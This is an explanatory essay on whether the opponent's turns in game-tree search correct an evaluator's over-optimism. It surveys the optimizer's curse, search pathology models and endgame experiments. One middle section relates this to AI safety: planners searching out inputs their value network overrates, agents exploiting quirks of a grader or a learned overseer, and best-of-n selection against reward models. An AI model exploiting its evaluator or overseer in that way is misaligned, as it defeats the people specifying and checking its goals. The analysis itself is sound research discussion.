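# Does the Opponent in Game Search Correct an Over-Optimistic Evaluator?

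## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves by search. From the current position, the program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on, building a tree of future positions. The tree grows too fast to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and uses a function called the *evaluator* to estimate how good each position there is. People wrote the evaluator by hand in older chess programs, but newer ones usually use a neural network. Either way, its score is only an estimate of the position's true value, which is the result that perfect play by both sides would bring.

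Deeper search usually makes a game-playing program play better, which is puzzling because every evaluator makes mistakes. A program that looks at a million positions and steers towards the best-scoring ones ought to end up in positions that its evaluator scores too high, and a program that looks at a billion ought to do so more often. Yet Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained two different neural evaluators for Connect Four, and deeper lookahead improved play with both. Deeper search can also make play worse, which is usually called *search pathology*. Nguyen and Ramanujan describe it as a paradox, first observed in game search, in which more effort leads to worse decisions.

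One explanation for why search normally works in games is that the opponent corrects the evaluator's over-optimism. Half the turns in the tree belong to the opponent, and the program assumes that the opponent will choose the moves that are worst for the program. If a line of play looks better than it is, the opponent's replies should expose the flaw. When developers use a learned score to select among a language model's outputs, there is no opponent to expose the outputs that the score overrates. If this explanation is right, the success of search in games is little evidence of how far developers can safely push that kind of selection.

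Another explanation for why search helps is that a deeper search reaches more positions where the rules settle the result, such as checkmate or four in a row, so the program doesn't need to estimate their value. This benefit doesn't depend on having an opponent, so the fact that search helps is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### A tree with two moves

Suppose we can play one of two moves, A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program applies the evaluator to the four positions that follow these replies, which are the *leaves* of the tree. Scores run from −10 (a certain loss) to +10 (a certain win), always from our point of view.

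| Our move | Opponent's reply | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +9 | 0 |
| A | A2 | −4 | −4 |
| B | B1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | B2 | +3 | +3 |

The evaluator scores three leaves correctly and overrates A1 by nine points. From the choosing agent's perspective, a score above the true value is an *optimistic error* and a score below it is a *pessimistic error*.

If the evaluator, applied directly, gives +5 to the position after move A and +2 to the position after move B, a program that does no further search plays A. A program that looks one reply deeper uses *minimax*. It keeps the lowest score at levels where the opponent moves (*MIN layers*) and the highest at levels where we move (*MAX layers*). Move A receives the lower of +9 and −4, which is −4, and move B receives +1. The program plays B, which is correct. The −4 and the +1 are *backed-up values*, the values that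 positions receive from the search below them. Reply A2 is a *refutation*, a reply that shows a move to be worse than it looked. The inflated +9 did not affect the outcome, and a larger overestimate of the same reply would not have affected it either.

Programmers often write minimax in an equivalent form, *negamax*, which measures every value from the side of the player whose turn it is and flips the sign at each turn. Boige and colleagues state it as

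$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,[\,R(s,a) - \gamma V(f(s,a))\,]$$

where $s$ is a position, $a$ a legal move, $f(s,a)$ the position after that move, $R$ any result that the rules award at once, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 on later results. In the example, with no discount, the position after A is worth the higher of −9 and +4 to the opponent, so +4, and therefore −4 to us.

Many Go programs do not take a strict minimum. They use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which samples lines of play, averages the leaf values below each move, and gives more samples to promising moves. With equal samples for every reply, A averages +2.5 and B averages +2, so the program would wrongly prefer A. But at the opponent's turn "promising" means promising for the opponent, and sampling drifts towards A2. Once nine samples in ten go there, the average for A is −2.7. The refutation still does its work under MCTS,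 only gradually, and an overrated leaf lingers in the average for a while. (Averaging has its own attraction, which AlphaZero's developers stressed: errors in opposite directions partly cancel.)

### What the opponent's turn does to errors

A MIN layer keeps only the reply to each move that the evaluator scores lowest for us, so it tends to discard optimistic errors. In a tree with two moves and two replies to each, barring ties, the highest-scoring leaf can never set the final value because the other reply to the same move scores lower. A move's value comes out too high only if the evaluator overrates the opponent's best reply and scores every other reply above the move's true value, whereas a single badly underrated reply is enough to make it too low. This asymmetry grows with the number of replies.

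So the correction has a drawback, which is that the simulated opponent also picks out our pessimistic errors. If the evaluator in the table scored B1 at −6 instead of +1, B would back up to −6 and A to −4. The program would then play A, which is truly worth −4, even though B is truly worth +1. For the opponent, the error at B1 is an optimistic one, and the opponent's turn is as exposed to optimistic errors as ours is.

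The simulated opponent also has no knowledge of its own, because it is the same evaluator with the sign reversed. Suppose the original table is restored, but the misjudgement that added nine points to A1 also adds nine to A2, so that the refutation scores +5. The search treats A2 as the opponent's best reply, since +5 is below +9, but move A still backs up to +5 and the program plays into a refutation it has already examined. The opponent can expose a flaw only if the evaluator recognises the damage once the refutation has been played. Searching deeper may help. If the damage leads to the loss of a queen two moves later, a search that reaches that far will count the loss. But a few extra levels will change nothing if the evaluator misjudges every position of that type for the next twenty moves.

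This is a *shared error*, a mistake in the same direction on many related positions, so comparing those positions does not reveal it. A shared error can change the choice of move if it affects one branch but not the others. An equal error across the whole tree does not matter, since adding nine points to all four leaves would still leave B ahead.

The searching player's own turns can make this worse. The questioner in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a forum discussion of DeepMind's Go program, raised the possibility that in a losing position the search will prefer moves that hide the loss from the evaluator over moves that improve the chances but expose the weakness. The questioner called this a pet hypothesis and expected some other account of AlphaGo's design to be right. The mechanism is sound in theory, though, because a move that pushes the opponent's refutation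 beyond the search depth removes the only reply that would have lowered the move's score.

### The optimizer's curse

The expectation that search will find mistakes rests on a general result about choosing from estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average, because this choice tends to favour options whose estimates are too high. A reference entry, *Optimizer's curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

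*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general formula, for a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. With fresh test data for each selection, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. $\kappa_K$ grows slowly, from 0.85 for three candidates to about 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred, and the whole expression stays small if the scores are mostly signal. The curse can occur even with a single candidate. If that candidate is truly worse than the current version by $e$, and the measurement noise has standard deviation $e$, it passes the test only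 when noise raises its score by more than $e$, and the average error among the passes is about $1.53e$.

A shared error can do more harm than independent noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to data on a treatment whose level runs from 0 to 1. The line can match the historical data as closely as one likes, but the level it predicts to be best is 1, where the true outcome is zero, so none of the predicted benefit is real. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because optimising moves the decision to the one place where the model is wrong. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about decision rules in general. Optimisation can exploit a model's remaining errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

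When errors are independent, one layer of opposition can remove nearly all the optimism the curse produces. Suppose the four leaves in the tree of two moves, with two replies to each, are all truly worth 0, and each score has an independent standard normal error. A player free to pick any leaf takes the highest score, which averages +1.03. The minimax value is the second-lowest score two times in three and the second-highest one time in three, so it averages −0.10, which is slightly pessimistic. The noise remains, so a program can still pick the wrong move even when its values are unbiased.

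Selecting among a language model's outputs works like the free pick. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or other judgements to score such outputs, so it is an evaluator. In *best-of-n*, a program generates n outputs to the same prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, write the reward model as $\hat r$ and the quality people really want as $r^*$. The two roughly agree on typical outputs, but a larger n brings in more untypical ones, and accuracy often rises at first and then falls. If the four leaves of the table are four candidate answers, best-of-4 returns the one with a score of +9 and a true value of 0, and passes over the one truly worth +3. Raising n widens a single MAX layer. The procedure has no MIN layer, so nothing in it can turn a high score into a low one.

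### Planners that search for their evaluator's mistakes

The point also matters for AI safety, because many designs for capable agents combine a planner with a learned value function, which is also an evaluator. In a forum discussion of why safety properties should have to withstand deliberate attack, one participant asked where the attacker would come from. Another answered, "The planning module of the agent will try to break alignment." The example was an agent that uses MCTS over a learned world model and takes the action whose predicted outcome its value network rates highest. On this view, the agent's components are "working together to search for adversarial inputs", meaning inputs that the network scores abnormally high. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because the agent is only searching for the plans it rates best.

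The same participant added that such an agent would be drawn to flaws that produce wrongly high scores, but not to those that produce wrongly low ones. That is true of a planner acting alone. In a game, the opponent's turns have the opposite effect, because on those turns the search favors moves that score low for the agent, including those whose scores are wrongly low. The agent in the example uses AlphaZero's search method, but its tree has no opponent.

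A related concern applies when one AI system helps to supervise another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rated alignment proposals by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the learned helper meant to keep it aligned. It found some risk in all of them and a high risk in many. The ratings are subjective, as the article makes clear.

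Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts the worry but draws a different lesson from it. In essays from 2022, he objects to designing an agent to seek plans that a "grader" will rate highly. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. The two behave alike while they are young, but as the second child grows cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgement and begins to exploit them. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates him more highly when he spends time near the teacher. Turner ties this to the optimizer's curse, because the more options an agent compares by their grade, the more strongly it selects for those graded too highly.

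He does not think that a better grader would fix the design. He argues that in ordinary life it may be easier to judge plans than to invent them, but not when the inventor knows how the judge works and tailors plans to get past it. He was about 95% confident that people would not manage to train a grader that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence. He also regards setting one part of a system against another as wasted effort and a sign of bad design. He proposes instead an agent that cares about the outcome itself and uses its judgement to achieve it.

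In the forum discussion, a participant with similar views argued against the claim that planners exploit errors in their own evaluators. A general-purpose planner takes a goal as its input. An agent can use it to find a route across town or a way to earn a million dollars, and has no particular reason to give it the goal of maximizing the output of the agent's own value function. The participant compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from a model that generates realistic faces and keeping the five that a fallible face detector scores highest. Those five will very probably still be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the patterns that fool the detector.

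The analogy is a good one, and it describes best-of-n selection. As the other side replied, it holds as long as inputs that fool the evaluator are rare among the candidates and the number of candidates stays modest. A search can safely apply slightly less selection than it takes to reach the first fooling input, but nobody knows in advance how much that is. Both sides agreed that if an agent scores every possible future with its evaluator and chooses accordingly, the evaluator has to withstand attack. They disagreed about whether capable agents will work like that. A critic of Turner's position, in *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against*, suspects that they will come to. As a system matures, it may work out what its scattered values imply, merge them into one explicit function and optimise that function, which would then have to withstand attack too.

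This dispute hardly matters for game programs and best-of-n, since both are designed to select the options their evaluator scores highest. It is still unclear how much the opponent protects game programs from the evaluator's optimism, and the answer depends on several kinds of evidence. One question is whether alternating MAX and MIN layers removes optimism in real trees, where errors are seldom independent. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors in real trees change sign from one level to the next instead of accumulating. Another question is whether the simulated opponent sees what the searching player misses when both rely on the same evaluator. A third is whether designers can add an opponent that gives the same protection in tasks that don't have one.

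## What mathematical models say about errors in a game tree

The example with two moves contained a single bad score, in a place where the opponent could expose it. Real evaluators make errors all over the tree, and the effect of alternating MAX and MIN layers depends heavily on the kind of errors one assumes. The opponent's turns remove nearly all the optimism under some assumptions, but make the program's decisions worse under others.

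### Positions that are won or lost

Start with a game in which every position is either won or lost for us, and an evaluator that misjudges any position with probability 0.1, independently of the others. We have ten moves, and all of them lose. If the program scores the ten resulting positions directly, the chance that at least one of them looks won is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

so the program will see a win that isn't there about two times in three. This is the optimizer's curse again, with ten options.

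Suppose the program now looks one reply further, and each move has ten replies. A move looks won only if the position after every reply looks won. If all ten replies refute the move, the evaluator has to misjudge all ten positions, and the probability of that is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If only one reply refutes it, the evaluator has to misjudge that position and get the other nine right, and the probability is $0.1 \times 0.9^9 = 0.039$. With ten moves of this kind, the chance that at least one looks won is 0.33. So considering the opponent's reply almost eliminates false wins when many replies refute each move, but only halves their probability when few do.

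The evaluator's errors often make winning moves look lost. After a move that truly wins, we are winning whatever the opponent replies, so the move looks won only if the evaluator judges all ten replies correctly, which happens with probability 0.35. With probability 0.65, at least one of the opponent's ten losing replies looks good for the opponent, and our move looks lost. This probability is the same as before because the mistake is the same, with the players' roles reversed.

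This drawback can outweigh the benefit, so that looking at the opponent's replies makes the program much less optimistic but worse at choosing moves. Suppose one of our ten moves wins and nine lose, and the program picks at random among the moves that look won, or among all ten if none does. If it scores the ten positions directly, it picks the winning move 59% of the time. If it looks one reply further, it picks the winning move 41% of the time when every reply to a losing move refutes it, and 34% of the time when each losing move has a single refutation.

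Both effects disappear if the errors below each move are fully shared. Suppose that, again with probability 0.1, a single misjudgement affects everything below a move, so that all the replies to a losing move look won for us, or all the replies to a winning move look lost. A losing move then looks won one time in ten, however many refutations it has, and the chance that at least one of ten losing moves looks won returns to 0.65. The winning move looks lost only one time in ten, and the program finds it 59% of the time, as it did without the extra layer.

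### Scores on a scale

Most evaluators give a score on a scale, so suppose instead that all leaves have the same true value and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A player who can choose any of a million leaves will find one that scores about $4.9\sigma$ too high. This figure grows slowly but without limit as the tree gets larger.

With an opponent, it does have one. Let both players have $b$ moves in every position, let the opponent move last before the leaves, and let $x$ be the share of leaves that score above some threshold. The position just above a group of leaves takes their lowest score, so it exceeds the threshold only if all $b$ of them do, which has probability $x^b$. One level higher we choose, and the position exceeds the threshold unless all $b$ of its successors fall short. The share is now

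$$1 - (1 - x^b)^b$$

Each further pair of levels applies the same formula again. If the threshold is low, the share climbs towards 1, and if it is high, the share sinks towards 0. Exactly one threshold in between keeps the share as it was, and there

$$x^b + x = 1$$

In a deep tree, the root's value therefore settles at that threshold, a fixed quantile of the leaf scores. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved this in 1980. *Minimax functions on Galton-Watson trees* (Martin and Stasiński, 2018) explains that the result holds for any continuous distribution of scores.

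For $b = 10$ the solution is $x = 0.835$. The root takes a value that 83.5% of the leaves exceed, which with normal noise is about $0.97\sigma$ too low. If we move last before the leaves, the root is too high by the same amount. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tabulates the solutions for up to fifty moves per position. They correspond to shifts of about $0.30\sigma$ for two moves and $1.46\sigma$ for thirty-five, which is roughly the number in a chess position. Alternation therefore leaves a modest bias that stops growing with depth.

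Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied this kind of bias in the endgame of king and rook against king. It need not affect the choice of move, because it shifts every move's value by the same amount. The same is true for a player without an opponent, though. If each first move leads to equally many leaves with equally noisy scores, the noise inflates all the moves' values alike, and even an error of $4.9\sigma$ does little harm to the ranking.

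The opponent affects which move the program chooses when the evaluator is noisier below one move than another. Suppose each of two moves leads to a million leaves of the same true value, but the evaluator's noise is $\sigma$ below one move and $2\sigma$ below the other. Without an opponent, the program values the moves at $4.9\sigma$ and $9.7\sigma$ above their true value, so it chooses the branch where the evaluator is less accurate. With ten moves a turn and the opponent moving last, the values are $0.97\sigma$ and $1.95\sigma$ below the true value. The program then prefers the less noisy branch, but by only a fifth of the margin it had without an opponent. If the program moves last, it prefers the noisier branch, again by only a fifth of that margin.

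Alternation also shrinks the random scatter around the fixed quantile. Martin and Stasiński cite a theorem by Ali Khan, Devroye and Neininger that the scatter shrinks by a factor of $b^2x^{2(b-1)}$ with each round of a move and a reply. The factor is about 3.9 with ten moves per position and 1.5 with two. If every leaf below move A is truly better than every leaf below move B by the same small amount, the full advantage remains as the noise shrinks, so a deep enough search will almost certainly choose A.

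### Errors that build up along a line

Positions a few moves apart share most of their features, so an evaluator's errors about them are unlikely to be independent. A more realistic model lets the errors accumulate. *A noisy min-max game on trees* (Angel, Ray and Spinka, 2026) studies a tree in which every move is randomly assigned +1 or −1. Two players take turns choosing the path, one trying to make the sum of the numbers along it large and the other small. The paper treats this sum as the payoff of a game, but it can also represent an evaluator's error if all positions are truly equal and every move adds +1 or −1 to the error, which all later positions inherit.

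With ten moves in each position, a player choosing alone can almost always find a path on which every step is +1, so the error grows by 1 with each extra move of search depth. Angel and colleagues proved that with two players the sum stays within a limited range however long the game lasts, and that large sums are extremely rare. They computed that the sum in a long game is exactly 0 in 99.4% of trees with ten moves per position and in 49% of trees with two. This is close to what Boige and colleagues hypothesized about real trees. It also suggests that the opponent can still correct the error when leaves share a fair amount of it, since neighbouring leaves in this model have nearly all their errors in common.

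The result depends on a rough balance between errors in our favour and errors against us. *Random Minimax Game Trees* (Devroye and Kamoun, 1996) examines a tree in which each move adds 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise adds nothing. For $p$ in an interval around one half, the average gain per move is exactly one half, so small imbalances make no difference in the long run. Once $p$ is close to 1, the average gain is 1. If nearly every move adds error in our favour, the opponent can't find enough exceptions, and the error grows at the maximum rate.

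The opponent also needs a choice of replies. Martin and Stasiński let the number of moves vary randomly between positions. If the average number of moves, multiplied by the probability that a position offers only one, is greater than 1, the player to move has some chance of being able to keep the whole game in positions where the other player never has a choice. In a deep tree, the root's value then has a positive probability of reaching the end of the score range. With ten moves on average, this condition holds if more than a tenth of positions offer only one move. A long series of checks in chess comes close to this, because each check leaves the opponent few legal replies.

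### Search pathology

The drop from 59% to 34% in the win/loss example is a small case of search pathology, which researchers first found in very similar models. Around 1980, D. F. Beal and Dana Nau independently analysed minimax with an imperfect evaluator and found that searching deeper could make its results less reliable. Beal had hoped to show the opposite, and he called the result "disappointing" in a passage that Sadikov and colleagues quote.

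Nau then demonstrated the effect in a playable game that Pearl had invented for other purposes. The board is a large square grid filled at random with 1s and 0s. One player cuts it vertically into $b$ equal strips and keeps one, the other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece, and they continue until a single cell is left. The player who moved last wins if that cell holds a 1. The evaluator counts the 1s in the remaining piece, which is a sensible way to judge a position. Its accuracy improves sharply towards the end of the game, but in longer games deeper search still often led to worse decisions.

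*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares this game with a variant that has the same rules but fills the board differently. In the variant, every branch of the game tree receives a random +1 or −1, and a square holds a 1 if the sum along the path to it is positive. Squares close together in the tree therefore tend to be alike. The table shows how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one in games seven moves long, with 3,200 simulated games for each setting. A random choice would score 0.5.

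| Search depth | Independent squares, 2 moves per turn | Independent squares, 5 moves per turn | Similar neighbours, 5 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.538 | 0.998 |

When the squares are independent and each turn offers five moves, each extra level of search brings the program's choices closer to random guesses. But at depth six, where the search reaches to one move from the end of the game, the program was right every time in all three settings.

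Nau also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the evaluator gives its highest possible score to at least a certain share of positions, and each position's score depends only to a limited extent on the scores of others at the same level. If there are enough moves per turn, then as the search deepens it becomes almost certain that all moves receive the highest score, and the program has to choose at random. Alternating between the two players' choices moves the values of all branches closer together, and when the evaluator has few distinct scores, the branches end up with the same one.

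Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, describes the underlying fault in statistical terms. A program should estimate the minimax value of a position, but it computes the minimax of its estimates, which is generally a different number. Nau tried a procedure that treats each score as an independent probability of winning and combines these probabilities instead of taking their minimax. It eliminated the pathology in the board-splitting game and chose the right move more often than minimax did, but it won only slightly more games than minimax in a 3,200-game tournament between the two.

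### Early blunders and similar neighbours

Chess programs did not behave like this. Kaindl's *Minimaxing* describes an experiment with the program Belle in which each extra level of search raised its rating by about 250 points. Two explanations of the difference dominated the early debate.

Pearl argued that deeper search helps in real games because they can end early. He calculated that, in a class of games with independent values, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level of search to prevent pathology, where searching deeper makes decisions worse. Few evaluators improve that fast. But a blunder in a real game can lead to immediate defeat, where the program knows the result for certain. Deeper searches find more of these "traps", and a modest number of exact values in the tree can offset the noise that minimax adds.

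Abramson tested the idea on the board-splitting game. All its games last equally long, but some positions are already decided, such as a board with a complete row of 1s. He compared an evaluator that counts 1s with a version that also recognised some of these forced wins. For each board size, a player who searched ahead played 100 random games against one who looked only at the next move. The improved evaluator showed no pathology in any of the cases where the plain one did. It also helped in a game where the plain evaluator showed no pathology. A player searching to level 10 of that game's 12-level tree won 66 of the 100 games with the plain evaluator and 90 with the improved one.

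Kaindl doubted that literal traps explain much in chess. Judging by statistics from the chess program Merlin, finished games usually make up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search tree, and search is very useful even when it reaches none of them. He thought the idea worked better if a trap meant any forced loss of material. The opponent argument needs the kind of evaluator used in chess, which has no explicit knowledge of forks and double attacks but can count the pieces afterwards.

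The other explanation was that different moves in a position tend to lead to positions with similar true values. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, argued this in 1982, and Nau's comparison of the two board games supports it. Pearl disagreed. He thought that people believe in this similarity because they consider only reasonable moves, and that one stupid move can spoil almost any chess position. He wrote that the absence of pathology in common games means only that other processes mask the errors that minimax amplifies. Kaindl replied that a program searching every legal move spends most of its time on stupid moves, so most of the leaves it reaches hugely favour one side, and one more mistake would not change the result.

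Kaindl's argument is stronger for full-width chess search, but Pearl was right that the amplification is always present. In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) analyzed a single layer of search with two moves and an independent error rate $e$. The search misjudges the position with probability $e^2$ if both moves win, $e(1-e)$ if only one wins, and $1-(1-e)^2$ if both lose. For $e = 0.1$ these probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.19, so search amplifies error only in positions where every move loses. Any game that both sides can win has such positions, so *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* concludes that every such game should have some locally pathological sections.

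Wilson and colleagues built a version of minimax that tracks the probability of error as it backs up values, and keeps a position's direct score whenever that is more reliable than the search below it. In the board-splitting game with an artificial error rate of 10%, this version was the only one of three methods whose decisions did not get worse with depth. They acknowledge that natural evaluators violate the method's assumption, because an evaluator that misjudges one position will probably also misjudge the positions that follow from it.

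### Values that differ by degrees

In Beal's model, every position is either a win or a loss. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* replaced wins and losses with real numbers, gave the evaluator normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth, and kept the rest of the model equivalent. The pathology disappeared, even without assuming that neighbouring positions are similar.

Luštrek's explanation relies on one move changing a position's value by only a limited amount. If the game is undecided at the root, it is still nearly undecided a move or two later, but further down some positions are clearly won or lost. Noise of a fixed size can easily make a slight advantage look like a disadvantage, but it rarely does this to a large one. So the evaluator confuses wins with losses less often at greater depth, and Luštrek found that this error rate falls fast enough to counter the amplification.

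He also described how minimax reduces the noise itself. Take two siblings, or positions with the same parent, where we choose the one with the higher score. If the evaluator overrates the better sibling, the parent's score is too high, and the weaker sibling usually has no effect. If the evaluator underrates the better sibling, the weaker one may score higher, which raises the parent's score back towards its true value. The weaker sibling can also add error when the evaluator badly overrates it, but it reduces error more often.

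Suppose each score has a typical (root-mean-square) error of $\sigma$, and two siblings' true values differ by $\sigma$. The higher of the two scores then has a typical error of $0.89\sigma$ and is $0.20\sigma$ too high on average. If the true values are equal, the typical error stays at $\sigma$ and the average excess rises to $0.56\sigma$, so taking the higher score reduces the typical error only when the true values differ.

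This mechanism does not require an opponent. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007), in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?"), apply it both to minimax and to problem-solving searches that take a minimum at every level. The success of game search is therefore weaker evidence that the opponent helps, because some of the benefit would occur without one. The opponent does limit the bias. Another layer of our own choices would increase the $0.20\sigma$ bias, whereas a layer of the opponent's choices removes most of it. Searches without an opponent also have pathologies, and *Thinking Too Much* reports some degree of pathology in over 90% of the path-finding problems it examined.

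Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the competing explanations together and concluded that pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, nearby positions have dissimilar values, and the evaluator uses few distinct scores. Luštrek's model shows how the first and last of these conditions combine. Each layer of minimax discards all but one of the values below it, starting with the extremes, so a coarse scale soon shrinks to two values and the model reduces to Beal's. Common games mostly avoid pathology, but the 2010 study found it in certain parts of chess and in some variants of Kalah, a board game of sowing and capturing seeds.

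### Missed refutations and single winning moves

The models so far treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. Schrüfer gave them separate rates. Kaindl reports that Schrüfer found low error rates can then prevent pathology, provided that underestimates are almost absent.

It is easiest to see why by looking at each position from the side of the player to move. Let $u$ be the probability that the evaluator overlooks a win for that player, and $o$ the probability that it credits that player with a win that isn't there. Suppose there are ten moves in every position and exactly two of them win whenever the position is won. After one layer of search, a lost position looks won if the evaluator overlooks the other side's win after any of the ten moves, which has a probability of about $10u$. A won position looks lost only if the evaluator misjudges both winning moves, and the probability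 of that is about $o^2$. A second layer repeats the step with these new rates, so over a full round

$$u \to 100u^2, \qquad o \to 10o^2$$

Errors shrink with depth if $u$ is below about 1 in 100 and $o$ is below about 1 in 10. The limit is much stricter for $u$, the rate at which the evaluator overlooks a win for the player to move, which is the same as missing a refutation of the move just played. In this model, then, the opponent's turns help only if the evaluator rarely misses refutations, though it can make the opposite mistake about ten times as often. Kaindl complained that nobody had related Schrüfer's condition to what chess programs actually do.

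If each won position has only one winning move, the condition can't be met. Both error rates then grow about tenfold with every round, however small they start, until they are too large for the approximation to hold. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) studies games of this type. Its artificial games have a "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one throws away a win. At a critical rate of 1, every won position has only one winning move.

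The experiments ran UCT, the most common form of MCTS, for between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search on sets of 500 games. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the program spread its search widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. More search also worsened ordinary minimax's decisions in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

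Unlike minimax, MCTS can go wrong here even with a perfect evaluator. If the program explores very evenly, the value of a move becomes an average over everything below it. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions approaches the same figure below a winning move as below a losing one, so the averages no longer distinguish the moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for a critical rate of 1, but only under an extreme setting. For a search of 10,000 positions, the exploration constant must be above 200,000. In the experiments, much lower values were often enough to cause the problem.

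A wrong move can change the result as easily in chess as in the artificial games. Using deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish to approximate the true results, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that in 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move would change the result. Yet deeper search helps chess programs, probably because a mistake in chess has a more lasting effect on the evaluator's scores. In the artificial games, each position's score was sampled separately from the distribution of Stockfish's scores for won or lost positions in general. A chess move that gives up a win often does so by losing a piece, which changes the evaluator's score immediately and continues to affect it on later moves.

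### Errors that a whole branch shares

Most errors are probably neither independent nor fully shared, and the model with normal noise also covers the cases in between. Suppose our ten moves are truly equal, and let a fraction $s$ of the variance of each error be common to all the leaves below one move, with the rest independent. In a deep tree, the independent part shifts all ten scores by nearly the same amount, so the scores differ almost entirely because of the shared part. The program picks the move with the largest shared error, which averages $1.54\sqrt{s}\,\sigma$.

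With half the variance shared, the shared error comes to $1.1\sigma$. If a player without an opponent chooses among 100,000 leaves below each move, the independent part adds $3.1\sigma$, making the estimate $4.2\sigma$ too optimistic. With alternating turns and the opponent moving last, the independent part contributes $-0.7\sigma$, for a total of $0.4\sigma$. The opponent removes nine tenths of the excess from the program's estimate, but the shared error that decides the move is $1.1\sigma$ in both cases.

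A more accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the opponent has improved the choice of move. The opponent protects that choice against isolated overestimates and against branches where the evaluator is unusually noisy, as long as the opponent has several replies to choose from and the evaluator rarely misses a refutation. It gives no protection against a misjudgement that covers everything below a move until the search gets past the misjudged positions.

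## Experiments on games whose true values are known

The mathematical models disagree because they make different assumptions about the evaluator's errors, so it makes sense to measure those errors in a real game. This requires knowing each position's true value, which is the result of perfect play. For chess endgames with few pieces, a *tablebase* stores the true value of every position. For small games such as Connect Four, a *solver* can calculate it on demand. With either tool, an experimenter can check whether a score is too high or too low, and whether searching deeper led to a better move.

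### King and rook against king

In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the endgame in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. Their table lists 28,056 positions with Black to move and gives the number of moves White needs to force checkmate against the best defence. The longest wins take 16 moves. Lower numbers are better for White, so White minimizes and Black maximizes.

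They added normally distributed noise to the entries of this perfect evaluator. The noise favoured White as often as Black, and its standard deviation ranged from a quarter of a move to 20 moves. They then ran minimax to depths of up to 32 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and compared the backed-up values with the original entries. Searches this deep were possible because each one reused the stored results of the search two plies shallower.

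The search program recognised stalemates and lost rooks with certainty, but not checkmates, because mated positions received noise like all the others. This helps to separate the two explanations of why search works. The explanation that needs no opponent is that search benefits from reaching certain wins. White could not benefit in that way here, but the program could still detect with certainty when Black could reply by capturing the rook.

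Search hardly reduced the typical distance between the backed-up values and the true ones. This error fell slightly, stayed level or grew with depth when the noise was below about three moves, and it only grew when there was more noise. Search helped so little because the backed-up values were too low on average at every noise level, which made them too optimistic for White. This bias increased with the noise, and most of it appeared in the first two plies of search. White made the last choice before the leaves and tended to pick scores that were too low, so Black then had to choose among values that were mostly too low already.

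In a simple model, Black's choice undoes some of the bias. Suppose White always has four equally good moves, Black always has two equally good replies, and the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of White's four scores is on average $1.0\sigma$ too low. Black takes the higher of two such values, which reduces the bias to $0.63\sigma$. Over further rounds the bias grows to about $1.4\sigma$ and levels off. White usually has more moves than Black in the real endgame too, because White's rook can have up to 14 moves in addition to the king's eight.

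Sadikov and colleagues then removed the bias. If $x_i$ is the backed-up value of position $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its true value, the bias is the average of $\mu_i - x_i$ over all $N$ positions, and the error that remains is

$$\sigma' = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mu_i - (x_i + \text{bias})\right)^2}$$

By this measure, search helped a great deal. For noise below three moves, the remaining error dropped sharply as search depth increased and then levelled off. For higher noise, the error dropped at first and then rose again.

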